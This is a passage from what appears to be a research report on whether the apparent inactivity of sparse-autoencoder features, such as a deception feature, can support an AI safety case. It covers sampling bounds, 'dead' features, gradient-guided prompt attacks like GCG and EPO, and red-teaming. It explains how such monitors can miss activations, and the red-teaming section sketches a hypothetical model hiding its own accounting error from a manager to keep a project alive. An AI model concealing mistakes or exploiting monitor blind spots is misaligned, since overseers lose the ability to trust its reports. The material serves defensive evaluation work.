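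Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer should expect after a period without failures. They use Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the probability that a system survives a further time t after running without failure for a time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after a billion hours without failure, there is only an even chance of another billion without one. The same formula applies approximately to conversations. After a million conversations without a hit, the probability that the next 100 million also produce none is 1/101, or about 1%. An observer who knows only the test result should therefore be 99% confident that the feature will activate on the first full day of service.

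An observer with good reasons to expect a low rate could be more optimistic, but those reasons would have to come from outside the sample. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, after testing for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins.

Engineers still use statistical testing despite this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their argument still valid about twenty years after making it, but denied that they had ever meant to set a fixed numerical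 limit. Faster computers allow much longer tests, but doubts about the test equipment then become more important, including doubts about the procedure that decides whether each output is correct.

If the logging code reads the wrong layer, or the developers load the wrong version of the dictionary, even a test on a billion conversations can record zero hits for a feature that does activate. If there is a 1% chance of such a mistake, no sample size can make the developers more than about 99% confident in the bound on the feature's activation rate. They can rule out some mistakes by adding texts known to activate the feature and checking that the test counts them.

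### Inputs that are not independent

The probability of zero hits in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ only if the inputs are independent. Tokens from the same document are not independent, because they share a topic, a style and often phrases. If a feature activates on one token of a contract, it is more likely to activate on the next.

Neuronpedia is a public website that shows what activates SAE features. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site's pages for a set of Gemma 2 2B dictionaries are based on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million token positions per layer. If a feature never activates in that sample and the tokens are independent, the rule of three bounds its rate at about one token in 1.6 million. But if the feature activates on every token of certain passages and nowhere else, the sample contains only 36,864 independent chances to find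 it, and its rate could be as high as one token in 12,000.

Conversations can be correlated as well. Suppose a developer collects a million conversations by taking 100 from each of 10,000 users, and finds no hits. If each user's conversations either all activate the feature or all don't, the sample is effectively one of 10,000 users, and the bound is 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million. The true bound lies between the two, depending on how alike each user's conversations are. Automated customers make this worse, because one company's program may send the same template thousands of times with only a name changed. The developer can avoid the problem by drawing each conversation separately from all traffic. If that is impossible, the calculation should count users or customers instead of conversations.

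### A corpus that differs from real use

Researchers often sample from a public corpus because they have no access to real conversations. The bound then applies only to that corpus. Littlewood and Strigini write that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites. At the time, they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

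Suppose that a share s of real conversations is of a kind that the corpus lacks, such as long sessions in which the model operates a computer. The sample gives no evidence about these conversations, and the feature might activate on all of them, so the bound on the overall rate is about s + 3/n. If s is 1%, the bound cannot fall below 1%, even with a billion samples. A kind of conversation that the corpus contains, but too rarely, weakens the bound less. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in real use as in the corpus, the bound is at most ten times 3/n.

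Liu and colleagues built an automated agent that interprets SAE features, partly by placing single tokens in short templates and checking which ones activate the feature. For one feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, they tried 255,994 tokens, the model's whole vocabulary apart from a few special tokens, each directly after the marker that starts a text. None activated the feature. When they put the word "Despite" before each token, 39 did, including "soundness" and "flawless". Even a test of nearly every one-token text therefore couldn't show that the feature never activates, because adding one word made some of the same tokens activate it.

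The choice of corpus also affects what researchers think a feature means. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this years before anyone applied SAEs to large language models. The researchers studied individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They took about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a neuron most strongly.

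Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they fit neither pattern. Someone who had looked at only one dataset could have confidently labeled the neuron, but the label would have failed on the next dataset.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked for a shared pattern in the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and both annotators found one in about 80% of cases, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sets of sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that the model uses the direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues favour the explanation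 that each dataset covers only a narrow slice of English, and that these slices lie in different regions of the model's internal space. The most extreme sentences in any direction then come from a different region for each dataset, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be about similar things.

One of their minor results is directly relevant to inactivity claims. For each neuron, they compared the range of its ten highest activations across each pair of datasets. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top activations in one dataset were higher than any activation in the other. A developer who set τ between the two ranges would find at least ten hits in one dataset and none in the other.

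Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the illusion because it uses the Pile, a corpus built from many smaller datasets, and studies neurons that promote one specific next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations arise only in one kind of text.

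SAEs should reduce the problem because they are designed to separate the meanings that a single neuron mixes, but the displayed examples can still be incomplete. Neuronpedia's passages also come from the Pile. For another layer-18 feature, Liu and colleagues found that the 45 example passages mostly showed activations on the English word "the". Their scan of the vocabulary found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the examples. Many were words for "in the" in Italian and other languages. These tokens may well occur elsewhere in the corpus. Liu and colleagues also chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. But a developer who used only those 45 passages to set τ or interpret the feature would have missed some of the tokens that activate it.

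### Changes in use over time

Even a perfect sample of last month's conversations may not represent future ones. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that the probability of failure per input stays constant. They note that if it changes, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing.

The way people use a language model can change within days, for example when a company connects it to a new tool or when millions of people try a popular prompt. Suppose a developer samples a million conversations spread evenly over ten weeks and finds no hits. The average rate over the ten weeks is then at most 3 in a million. Each week has only 100,000 sampled conversations, so the bound for any single week is 30 in a million. The sample gives no bound for the eleventh week unless the developer has reason to think that week will resemble the others.

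Changing the model has a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to become confident in the fix. If developers find an input that activates the feature and retrain the model to prevent this, the conversations they tested earlier no longer support a bound for the new model, so they have to start counting again from zero.

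### "Dead" features

SAE researchers who call a feature dead are also inferring inactivity from a finite sample, and sample sizes vary. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens, as Templeton and colleagues did. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) counts a feature as dead if it stays outside the top k for 5 million of the model's internal vectors in a row. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, define dead features as those that never activate on any input, but measure this on 100,000 examples, or 256,000 during training.

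The rule of three shows how much these labels establish, if we generously assume that the inputs are independent:

| Source | Inputs without an activation | Highest rate consistent with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, evaluation | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Simon and colleagues, training | 256,000 | 1 in 85,000 |
| *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* | 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
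| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million |

Even the strictest of these labels doesn't rule out many activations in a large service. If a service handles 100 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each per day, a feature that activates on one token in 3.3 million could activate in up to 30,000 of them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, defines a dead feature as one that never activates across the evaluation set, so the meaning of the label depends on the size of that set. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as dead even if it activated on up to four recent samples. Text written to activate a feature may also succeed where random text does not.

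Simon and colleagues defend their use of 100,000 examples by showing that the percentage of dead features barely changes when they use more. That is a good reason to use the number for comparing dictionaries, but it is not evidence that any particular feature never activates. In their standard dictionary of 8,192 features, eight features counted as dead could activate on the extra examples, and the percentage would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

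Their main subject is why features die, and the cause they find often has little to do with what the inputs contain. At the start of training, when the SAE's biases are zero, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of two parts:

wᵢ · h = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of h over all inputs. The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input. In some models, a few dimensions of h have large values that hardly change from one input to the next. If one dimension is always about 1,000 and the feature's weight on it is −0.01, it alone contributes −10. If the other dimensions vary by only about 1, they will practically never bring the pre-activation above zero. In a TopK dictionary, even features with moderately positive scores can stay inactive, because the same few features, those with the largest constant part, are selected for every input.

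Simon and colleagues measure the problem by the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists how much each dimension varies. For an untrained SAE, they derive the expected share of features whose pre-activation is negative on all N inputs in the sample:

share dead = Φ(−z/γ), with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The share of features that appear dead depends on the sample size N. With γ = 10, the formula gives about 34% for a sample of 100,000 and 27% for a sample of a billion, so nearly a fifth of the features that appear dead in the smaller sample would activate in the larger one. The formula assumes that the varying part follows a normal distribution and that the inputs are independent. Real activity sometimes has more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and then features the formula predicts are dead occasionally activate.

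The ratio γ predicted the observed shares well across 454 combinations of models and layers, with rank correlations of 0.82 for features that were always negative and 0.89 for features that never reached the top k. Subtracting μ from h before training removes the constant part. For the protein model AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. In the genomic model Evo1, however, 73% of features were still dead at the start, because four of the 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variation and these features pointed elsewhere. High learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can also kill features during training. Language models are less affected, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried.

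Before developers cite a feature's inactivity in a safety case, they should compare its average pre-activation with the standard deviation. If the average is 30 standard deviations below zero, the feature would probably stay inactive in a far larger sample too. But the reason would be a constant offset in the model's activity, which is there whether or not the model is planning to deceive anyone.

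## Optimising inputs to raise a feature's activation

A random sample contains an activating input only by luck, but someone who can see inside the model can try to build one. In input optimisation, a program starts from some text, calculates which small changes would raise the feature's activation, makes one, and repeats. This often raises the activation above any level found in a corpus. However, two runs on the same feature can give very different results. Nearly all the evidence also comes from features that activate fairly often on ordinary text.

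### From images to text

Researchers first did this with image models. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the technique in a 2017 article, *Feature Visualization*. An image is an array of numbers, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a feature, then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the feature's activation. After many repetitions, the image shows what the feature responds to. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* that the result is mostly noise unless the program also rewards smoothness. They describe a unit whose strongest dataset examples suggest that it detects clouds against the sky, but whose optimised image shows that it responds to fluffy things in general.

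Text is harder to optimise than images because tokens are discrete. A model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, which a program can adjust continuously, like a pixel value. But the adjusted vector usually doesn't match any token, and Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, note that replacing it with the nearest real token can leave the feature with a low activation. Trying every change is too slow, since Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows about 2.6 million single-token changes to a ten-token prompt.

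### Token swaps guided by the gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the model's gradient to decide which swaps to try. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for that token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the token's embedding, so the program can calculate a gradient as if the ones and zeros could vary smoothly. Let s be the score to raise, and let g(j, v) be the gradient of s with respect to the entry for token v at position j. Replacing token u with token v at position j then changes s by approximately

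g(j, v) − g(j, u)

A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for all 2.6 million swaps. GCG then works as follows:

1. Start with a prompt of fixed length, usually made of random tokens.
2. Estimate the effect of every possible swap.
3. At each position, list the k tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Create a batch of candidates, each with one token replaced by a random choice from these lists.
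5. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the highest true score.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new prompt.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) ran GCG on Gemma 2 2B for 50 rounds, with k = 512 and 32 candidates per prompt in each round. GCG tested only about one in 80,000 possible swaps per round, so its success depends heavily on the gradient estimates used to choose candidates.

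The gradient estimates are poor because a gradient is accurate only for small steps, and a token swap is a large one. Cardoso and colleagues found that the swaps that raised a feature's activation were spread almost evenly over the top 1,024 estimates, although the biggest gains came more often from near the top. They also drew replacement tokens from the model's own next-token predictions. Many of the swaps that helped had bad estimates, and the tokens whose effect was most underestimated were mostly punctuation and formatting.

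### Why an inactive feature gives no gradient

The obvious choice for s is the feature's activation, but this fails when the feature is inactive. In a ReLU SAE, the gradient of the activation fᵢ with respect to the model's internal vector h is

wᵢ if pᵢ > 0, and 0 if pᵢ < 0

If the feature is inactive at every position, all 2.6 million estimates are zero and GCG has no guidance in picking candidates. Testing the candidates doesn't help much, because nearly all also score zero. The search is then no better than trying random tokens until one activates the feature.

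The pre-activation pᵢ doesn't have this problem, because its gradient is wᵢ whether or not the feature is active. In the toy dictionary from the first section, feature C has an activation of zero at both (3, 1) and (2, 2), but its pre-activation is −1.5 at the first and −0.1 at the second. A search that uses pre-activations therefore moves to the second point and continues from there, even though both activations are zero. Activations in JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries have the same problem over a wider range, since these dictionaries also set some positive scores to zero.

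A feature that is claimed never to activate is inactive almost everywhere, so the developers should maximise its highest pre-activation at any position in the text and check whether it reaches τ. Shabalin and colleagues maximised a similar quantity, dᵢ · h, without the bias or the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. But dᵢ is the direction that the SAE uses to rebuild h, and in a trained SAE it can differ from wᵢ, so text that maximises dᵢ · h may not maximise the pre-activation. In another experiment they kept the ReLU but first added a constant c to the score so that negative scores would still have a gradient, which works only for scores above −c.

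Even the pre-activation can be misleading when it is low. In an earlier example, an ordinary legal contract raised the pre-activation of a deception feature. A search that starts from random text might therefore find contracts before deception and get stuck there, because small changes to a contract don't turn it into a deceptive plan. Cardoso and colleagues also warn that such interference matters most when activations are low.

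### Beam search

Beam Search-Based Adversarial Attack (BEAST), introduced by Sadasivan and colleagues in 2024, builds a prompt from left to right without using gradients. The version that Cardoso and colleagues tested keeps 128 partial prompts and, for each one, samples 32 candidates for the next token from the model's own predictions. It scores the resulting 4,096 prompts, keeps the best 128, and repeats until the prompts are ten tokens long. Each run of the model provides both the score of the current prompt and the predictions for the next token.

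BEAST can't change earlier tokens. Cardoso and colleagues measured the activation at the last token, so they expect BEAST to produce "foo foo foo" for a feature that responds only to the word "foo", even if different text before the last "foo" would activate the feature more strongly.

### Adding a fluency penalty

GCG usually produces gibberish. To get more natural text, Thompson and colleagues developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which maximises

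L(x) = s(x) − λ · CE(x)

CE(x) is the prompt's cross-entropy under a language model, which is the average of −ln P(token | preceding tokens) over the prompt. It is low when each token is easy to predict. The weight λ sets the trade-off between activation and fluency.

Two prompts that EPO found for a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B show the effect of λ. The neuron responds to phrases such as "for example".

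| End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| "KKril%). example," | 10.16 | 8.16 | 9.34 | 2.00 |

The garbled prompt scores higher at λ = 0.1 and the fluent one at λ = 1. Nobody knows in advance which λ suits a feature, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues kept eight prompts, with values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, EPO creates variants of all eight by gradient-guided swaps, pools them, and selects the best for each λ. The resulting prompts range from fluent ones with moderate activations to garbled ones with high activations. With one prompt and λ = 0, EPO is the same as GCG.

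*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) added two variants. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives the current prompts and their scores to the language model GPT-4o and asks for similar but more natural prompts. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, plus a few others chosen at random, and has another language model, LLaDA, rewrite the rest. LLaDA can fill gaps in the middle of a text because it uses the words on both sides.

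### ADAPT

ADAPT, by Cardoso and colleagues, combines beam search with gradient-guided swaps. It first runs several separate beam searches, which can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt, and keeps the best prompts from each. In every later round, it makes either gradient-guided swaps or swaps drawn from the model's predictions, with equal probability. It keeps the prompts in three groups descended from different beam searches and reserves at least two places for each group, so variants of one good prompt can't displace all the others. ADAPT also phases in a fluency penalty, so that it hardly restricts the early rounds.

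### Conflicting results on EPO and GCG

*ContextBench* tests how well these methods activate 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues chose the features by hand to vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they activate on single tokens or whole passages. They counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because very low values often mean the text is repetitive. They compared these prompts with the corpus passages that activate each feature most strongly, and with prompts that GPT-4o wrote after being given those passages and a description of the feature.

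| Method | Higher than the corpus passages | Higher than GCG |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% of features | 92.4% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| GCG | 68.8% | – |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 17.9% |

The percentages seem to describe only the 102 Gemma features, because nearly identical figures appear in an appendix limited to those features. The size of the optimised prompts' advantage is also uncertain. On average, EPO's prompts within the fluency range reached 3.1 times the highest activation recorded in the corpus. But one passage from the corpus itself reached 35 times that recorded maximum, so the maximum must be too low for at least one feature.

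For some features, the search also corrected the label. The corpus examples for one feature were about recent celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another feature mostly responds to the number "1", and its published description misled GPT-4o.

Cardoso and colleagues tested four methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B across six layers. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST on 84.0%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, whereas EPO beat GCG in *ContextBench*.

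Much of the conflict comes from how the two studies score prompts. *ContextBench* discards prompts outside the fluency range, which excludes most of GCG's output and leaves GCG with no valid prompt for about a fifth of the Gemma features. Cardoso and colleagues compare raw activations, so GCG's gibberish counts, while EPO is at a disadvantage because it optimises partly for fluency, which doesn't improve its score.

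The other difference is how many independent attempts each method gets. In *ContextBench*, GCG optimised one prompt per run, while EPO kept eight. Cardoso and colleagues let GCG optimise six prompts separately and took the best. They also gave EPO six prompts, but these compete and tend to become minor variations of one prompt. Having only one prompt per run probably explains why GCG's average in *ContextBench* is lower than EPO's even without the fluency filter, at 2.2 against 3.3 times the corpus maximum. When Graham and colleagues maximised the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the peak, GCG beat EPO on 68% of features, even within the fluency range. GCG produced about 2,400 prompts in that test, against about 300 in the main one.

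So neither study shows that EPO or GCG is better in general. For a claim about all inputs, the results support using ADAPT, or GCG with many separate starts. If the claim covers only fluent text, EPO and its variants are more suitable.

### Getting stuck

All these methods can stop at a local optimum, a prompt that is far from the best possible but that no single swap improves. Suppose a feature responds to the word "sabotage", which the model's tokenizer splits into "sabot" and "age". Swapping in either token alone doesn't activate the feature, so nothing leads the search to make the first swap. Thompson and colleagues point out that a fluency penalty makes this worse, because half a word looks very unnatural.

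Across 60 EPO runs on the "for example" neuron, each starting from a different random prompt, the highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Above 5, the neuron responds almost only to phrases about examples, so 5 would be a sensible threshold τ. A developer who ran the search only once could have reached just 2.4 and reported that the neuron never reaches its threshold.

GCG's results can vary widely even between runs from the same starting prompt. Cardoso and colleagues chose 50 features that were mostly hard for GCG and ran it three times from each of two starting prompts. Runs from the same prompt differed only in their random choices, yet the median gap between the highest and lowest result was 0.20 of the corpus maximum. If τ is 80% of the corpus maximum, one run might reach 90% and refute the claim, while another from the same prompt stops at 70%. The starting prompt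 also mattered. In 62% of comparisons, a prompt that the model had written led to higher activations than one made of random tokens.

Thompson and colleagues restart EPO every 30 rounds from a single surviving prompt to escape local optima, but Graham and colleagues report that EPO often gets stuck even with restarts. ADAPT relies on its separate groups for the same purpose, and EPO-Assist relies on GPT-4o, which can change many words at once.

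The easiest remedy is to run the search many more times. One run took about 80 seconds in Cardoso and colleagues' setup, so 1,000 runs on one feature would take less than a day on a single graphics processor. A commercial model is far larger than Gemma 2 2B and would need much more computing power, but a safety case may depend on only a few high-concern features. If the developers found the feature in a base model, they can also start some runs from the texts that activated it there.

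### Searching for combinations of features

Safety claims may involve several features. If the claim is that no feature in a group ever activates, the developers can search for each one separately, because a single activation refutes it. It is harder to activate two features together. A search that maximises the sum of their scores can put all its effort into the easier one. Cardoso and colleagues and Shabalin and colleagues instead used a combination that rewards balance:

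(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Here a and b are the two scores. If both are 1, the result is 1,024. If one is 2 and the other is 0, the result is only 2, although the scores have the same sum.

With this method, Cardoso and colleagues activated a feature for Marvel films and a feature for magnets with one prompt that contained the words "Stark magnet". The method failed for other pairs, especially when each feature responded to its own narrow set of words. Testing the rule suggested in the first section, which ignores harmful intent in fiction, would require a search that raises the harmful-intent feature and keeps the fiction feature low. Neither study tried this, but a program could do it by subtracting the fiction feature's score from the harmful-intent feature's score.

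Researchers can also use the same kind of search to look for text that weakens a tendency. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses it to find natural-language prompts that steer a model away from tendencies such as flattering the user. A developer who added such a prompt to the system prompt would have to specify it in the claim.

### All the tested features were known to activate

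We can infer little from these success rates about features that never seem to activate. Graham and colleagues excluded features active on fewer than 0.001% of tokens because results for such features would be hard to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues chose features using statistics about each feature's strongest corpus examples, so they could not choose a feature that had none.

The rarest features that *ContextBench* allows are active on 0.001% of tokens, which is still a high rate compared with what a safety case needs. Suppose the safety case claims that at most one conversation in a million activates the feature. If each conversation has 5,000 tokens and an activating conversation contains one activating token, the feature can be active on at most one token in five billion. A rate of 0.001% is 50,000 times as high.

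Rarer features are probably harder to activate. If a feature responds to thousands of ordinary phrases, many random prompts will be a few token swaps away from one of them. A feature that needs a particular combination of tokens may have no match that close, and its pre-activation may not rise until most of the combination is in place. In *ContextBench*'s separate tests with planted triggers, EPO never recovered a trigger longer than one token.

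However, a phrase can be rare in a corpus and still resemble common ones. Thompson and colleagues found that the misspelling "exmaple" strongly activates the "for example" neuron, as do odd combinations such as "example f.ie.", which they were unlikely to find in a corpus. Optimisation is good at finding such rare variants of common phrases, but there is much less reason to expect it to work for a feature that no common phrase activates.

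The prompts in these studies were also short, from about 10 to 36 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about long conversations. The developers could hold the rest of a long conversation fixed and optimise only one message or web page within it. In another part of *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues did this on a small scale by changing one sentence in a short story to make a chosen word more likely to come next. To make "rash" the next word in a story about a health plan, EPO produced text about shingles and fever, which made the word likely in the sense of the skin condition instead of the intended sense, "hasty". A search for inputs that activate a deception feature may likewise reach τ with text unrelated to deception, and the developers' rule for counterexamples has to cover such cases.

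### How natural the text should be

Graham and colleagues give several reasons to prefer fluent prompts. Such prompts are more likely to occur in real use, harder for a filter to detect, and more informative about what the feature responds to. The first reason is the strongest for a claim about ordinary use.

However, *ContextBench* uses a generous fluency range, with an upper limit of 9 for cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues found that ordinary text, in passages as short as their prompts, had an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary. The limit of 9 is almost five standard deviations above their average, and the garbled "KKril%)" prompt, at 8.16, would have passed. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompt lengths. Human ratings of fluency in *ContextBench* closely followed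 cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.94 over 80 texts, which supports cross-entropy as a measure of fluency but doesn't justify a cut-off of 9.

Optimisation may lose its advantage over sampling under a stricter limit on cross-entropy. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. EPO reached higher values without a limit on cross-entropy, but the scan did slightly better when EPO's prompts had to stay below 6. One scan can also cover thousands of directions, while EPO has to run separately for each. Random directions may behave differently from SAE features, but the comparison is still a reason not to rely on optimisation alone for a claim about ordinary text.

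A fluency penalty also weakens the search. When Cardoso and colleagues added penalties of different strengths to GCG on their 50 hard features, stronger penalties led to lower activations. These results count against a possibility they had considered, that a penalty would help GCG avoid getting stuck in gibberish. A moderate penalty didn't make the prompts easier to understand either. Three raters judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. GCG did about equally well with and without the penalty, and ADAPT did clearly better. Prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings, so a feature's meaning can be recognisable even in garbled text.

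For an inactivity claim, the developers can avoid much of this trade-off, because the feature only has to reach τ. They can search without a penalty until a prompt does so, and then look for the most fluent prompt that still does:

minimise CE(x) subject to s(x) ≥ τ

With τ = 7 for the "for example" neuron, the fluent prompt in the earlier table would be enough to show that the neuron activates, and the garbled prompt's higher activation would add nothing. But even a fluent prompt that activates the feature is very weak evidence of how often it activates. At the average cross-entropy of ordinary text, a specific 12-token string has a probability of about 5 in 10²⁰, so the rate depends on how many other texts also activate the feature.

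Garbled prompts may also put the model in an unusual internal state. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find strange prompts that make a model respond much as it does to a given natural prompt. In the two models whose training text they could check, the optimised prompts used rarer tokens. Across 17 openly available models with up to 3 billion parameters, a simple classifier using only a few of a model's internal values distinguished the optimised prompts from the natural ones with high accuracy.

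If a feature activates only in such states, its label may not apply, since researchers chose the label by looking at ordinary text. The evidence for this is indirect, because Melamed and colleagues optimised prompts to match the model's output, not to raise a feature's activation, and the two kinds of prompt may differ internally. Setting the most distinctive internal values to zero usually didn't affect the optimised prompts much more than the natural ones, so the model may not rely on those values to process gibberish.

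Melamed and colleagues suggest using such a classifier to warn a provider when somebody enters an optimised prompt. If it worked well enough to block gibberish, the developers could better justify limiting their claim to fluent text. They would also have to test it on prompts from EPO and ADAPT, because prompts optimised for fluency may be harder to recognise than those from GCG.

Before the developers dismiss a garbled hit, they should find out which tokens matter. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied machine-generated prompts for six language models and found that the last token is often intelligible and strongly affects what the model writes, while some of the earlier tokens can be removed. The same may be true of prompts that activate a feature. If a garbled 12-token prompt still reaches τ after the developers cut it to three ordinary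 words, those words could appear in a real conversation.

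## Red-teaming guided by what the feature means

In feature-level red-teaming, people or language models write many inputs based on what a feature seems to mean, which input optimisation ignores. If researchers have labeled a feature "planned deception", a person can write a story, an email thread or a work assignment in which an AI system has a reason to deceive somebody, and check whether the feature activates. This method can produce long, realistic inputs that token swaps are unlikely to reach, but it depends on somebody having roughly the right idea of what activates the feature.

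### How the loop works

A red team can base its first hypotheses on the feature's published description, on the texts that activate it most strongly, or on how the model's output changes when researchers amplify it. The team then works in a loop:

1. It writes down several hypotheses about what activates the feature.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes varied texts that should activate the feature, and similar texts that should not.
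3. It runs the model on every text and records the feature's highest pre-activation.
4. If a text reaches τ, the team has an activating input. Otherwise it revises its hypotheses and returns to step 2.

As in optimisation, the pre-activation guides the search even when the feature is inactive. For example, texts about blackmail might bring it much closer to τ than texts about lying to a friend.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar loop with the language model GPT-5. Because the goal is to explain features, the loop starts from the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly. GPT-5 proposes several explanations, writes a text to test each one, and looks at the activations. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text. Neuronpedia described one feature of the model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't".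 But "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it at all, and GPT-5 narrowed the explanation to "can't".

To test the explanations, Han and colleagues had a language model write new sentences from each explanation alone. A sentence succeeded if it reached half of the feature's highest known activation. Averaged over 120 features from three models, 59% of sentences succeeded with the loop's explanations, compared with 30% for the Neuronpedia baseline. The rate ranged from 23% to 97% across layers. A search needs only one success, so even 23% would be enough if it applied to every feature. But a 23% average could also mean that about a quarter of the features activate easily and the rest never do.

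Tian and colleagues had much higher success rates in their sensitivity tests, where they used an easier standard and showed the language model the actual activating passages. A description leaves out details in the passages, so a red team should work from both when it can.

It is less clear how much the revisions help. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tested each hypothesis on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, with up to four rounds of revision, then ranked all the hypotheses for each feature. A revised hypothesis ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But in their worked examples, up to four revised hypotheses compete with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the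 time, so these percentages alone don't show that revision improves the hypotheses.

One feature's original description was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the revised hypotheses all mention informal French. A red team that relied on the original description could have written hundreds of English support requests without activating the feature.

### Long situations and correct hypotheses

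Suppose a feature activates only when the model has made a mistake, notices it later, and has a reason to hide it. A person can write a conversation that creates this situation. For example, the model keeps a company's accounts for twenty turns and enters a wrong figure in the third. Near the end, it finds the error just as a manager asks whether it has checked everything and warns that another mistake would end the project. A gradient-guided search would have to assemble thousands of tokens to create the same situation, and most single-token swaps would hardly change the score until the situation was complete.

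The team can also let the model write its own replies, which may reveal activations that occur only while it generates text. If such a conversation activates the feature, the developers will find it harder to argue that the input is outside the target distribution D.

These advantages are plausible, but the experiments on features have used short texts. Han and colleagues' instructions for additional tests specify sentences of 3 to 10 words. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) covers longer exchanges, but for eliciting behaviours rather than feature activations.

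The need for a correct hypothesis puts a ceiling on what more writing can achieve. Let q be the probability that one of the team's hypotheses is right, and r the probability that a text based on the right hypothesis activates the feature. If the team writes n such texts, their successes are independent, and we ignore lucky hits from wrong hypotheses, then

P(success) = q · (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

With q = 0.6 and r = 0.2, 20 texts give a 59% chance of success, and 2,000 texts give 60%. After the first few dozen texts, only new hypotheses help. A larger team may not produce them if everyone starts from the same label. One precaution is to give some members only the activating texts, without the label.

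### The GPT-4o baseline and EPO-Assist

*ContextBench* included a simple version of this approach. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o each feature's description and strongest corpus passages, and asked for one or two sentences that would activate the feature as strongly as possible. GPT-4o produced text within the fluency range for 75 features, and beat the corpus passages on only about 13 of them (17.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 26%). The texts in that range averaged 45% of the corpus maximum.

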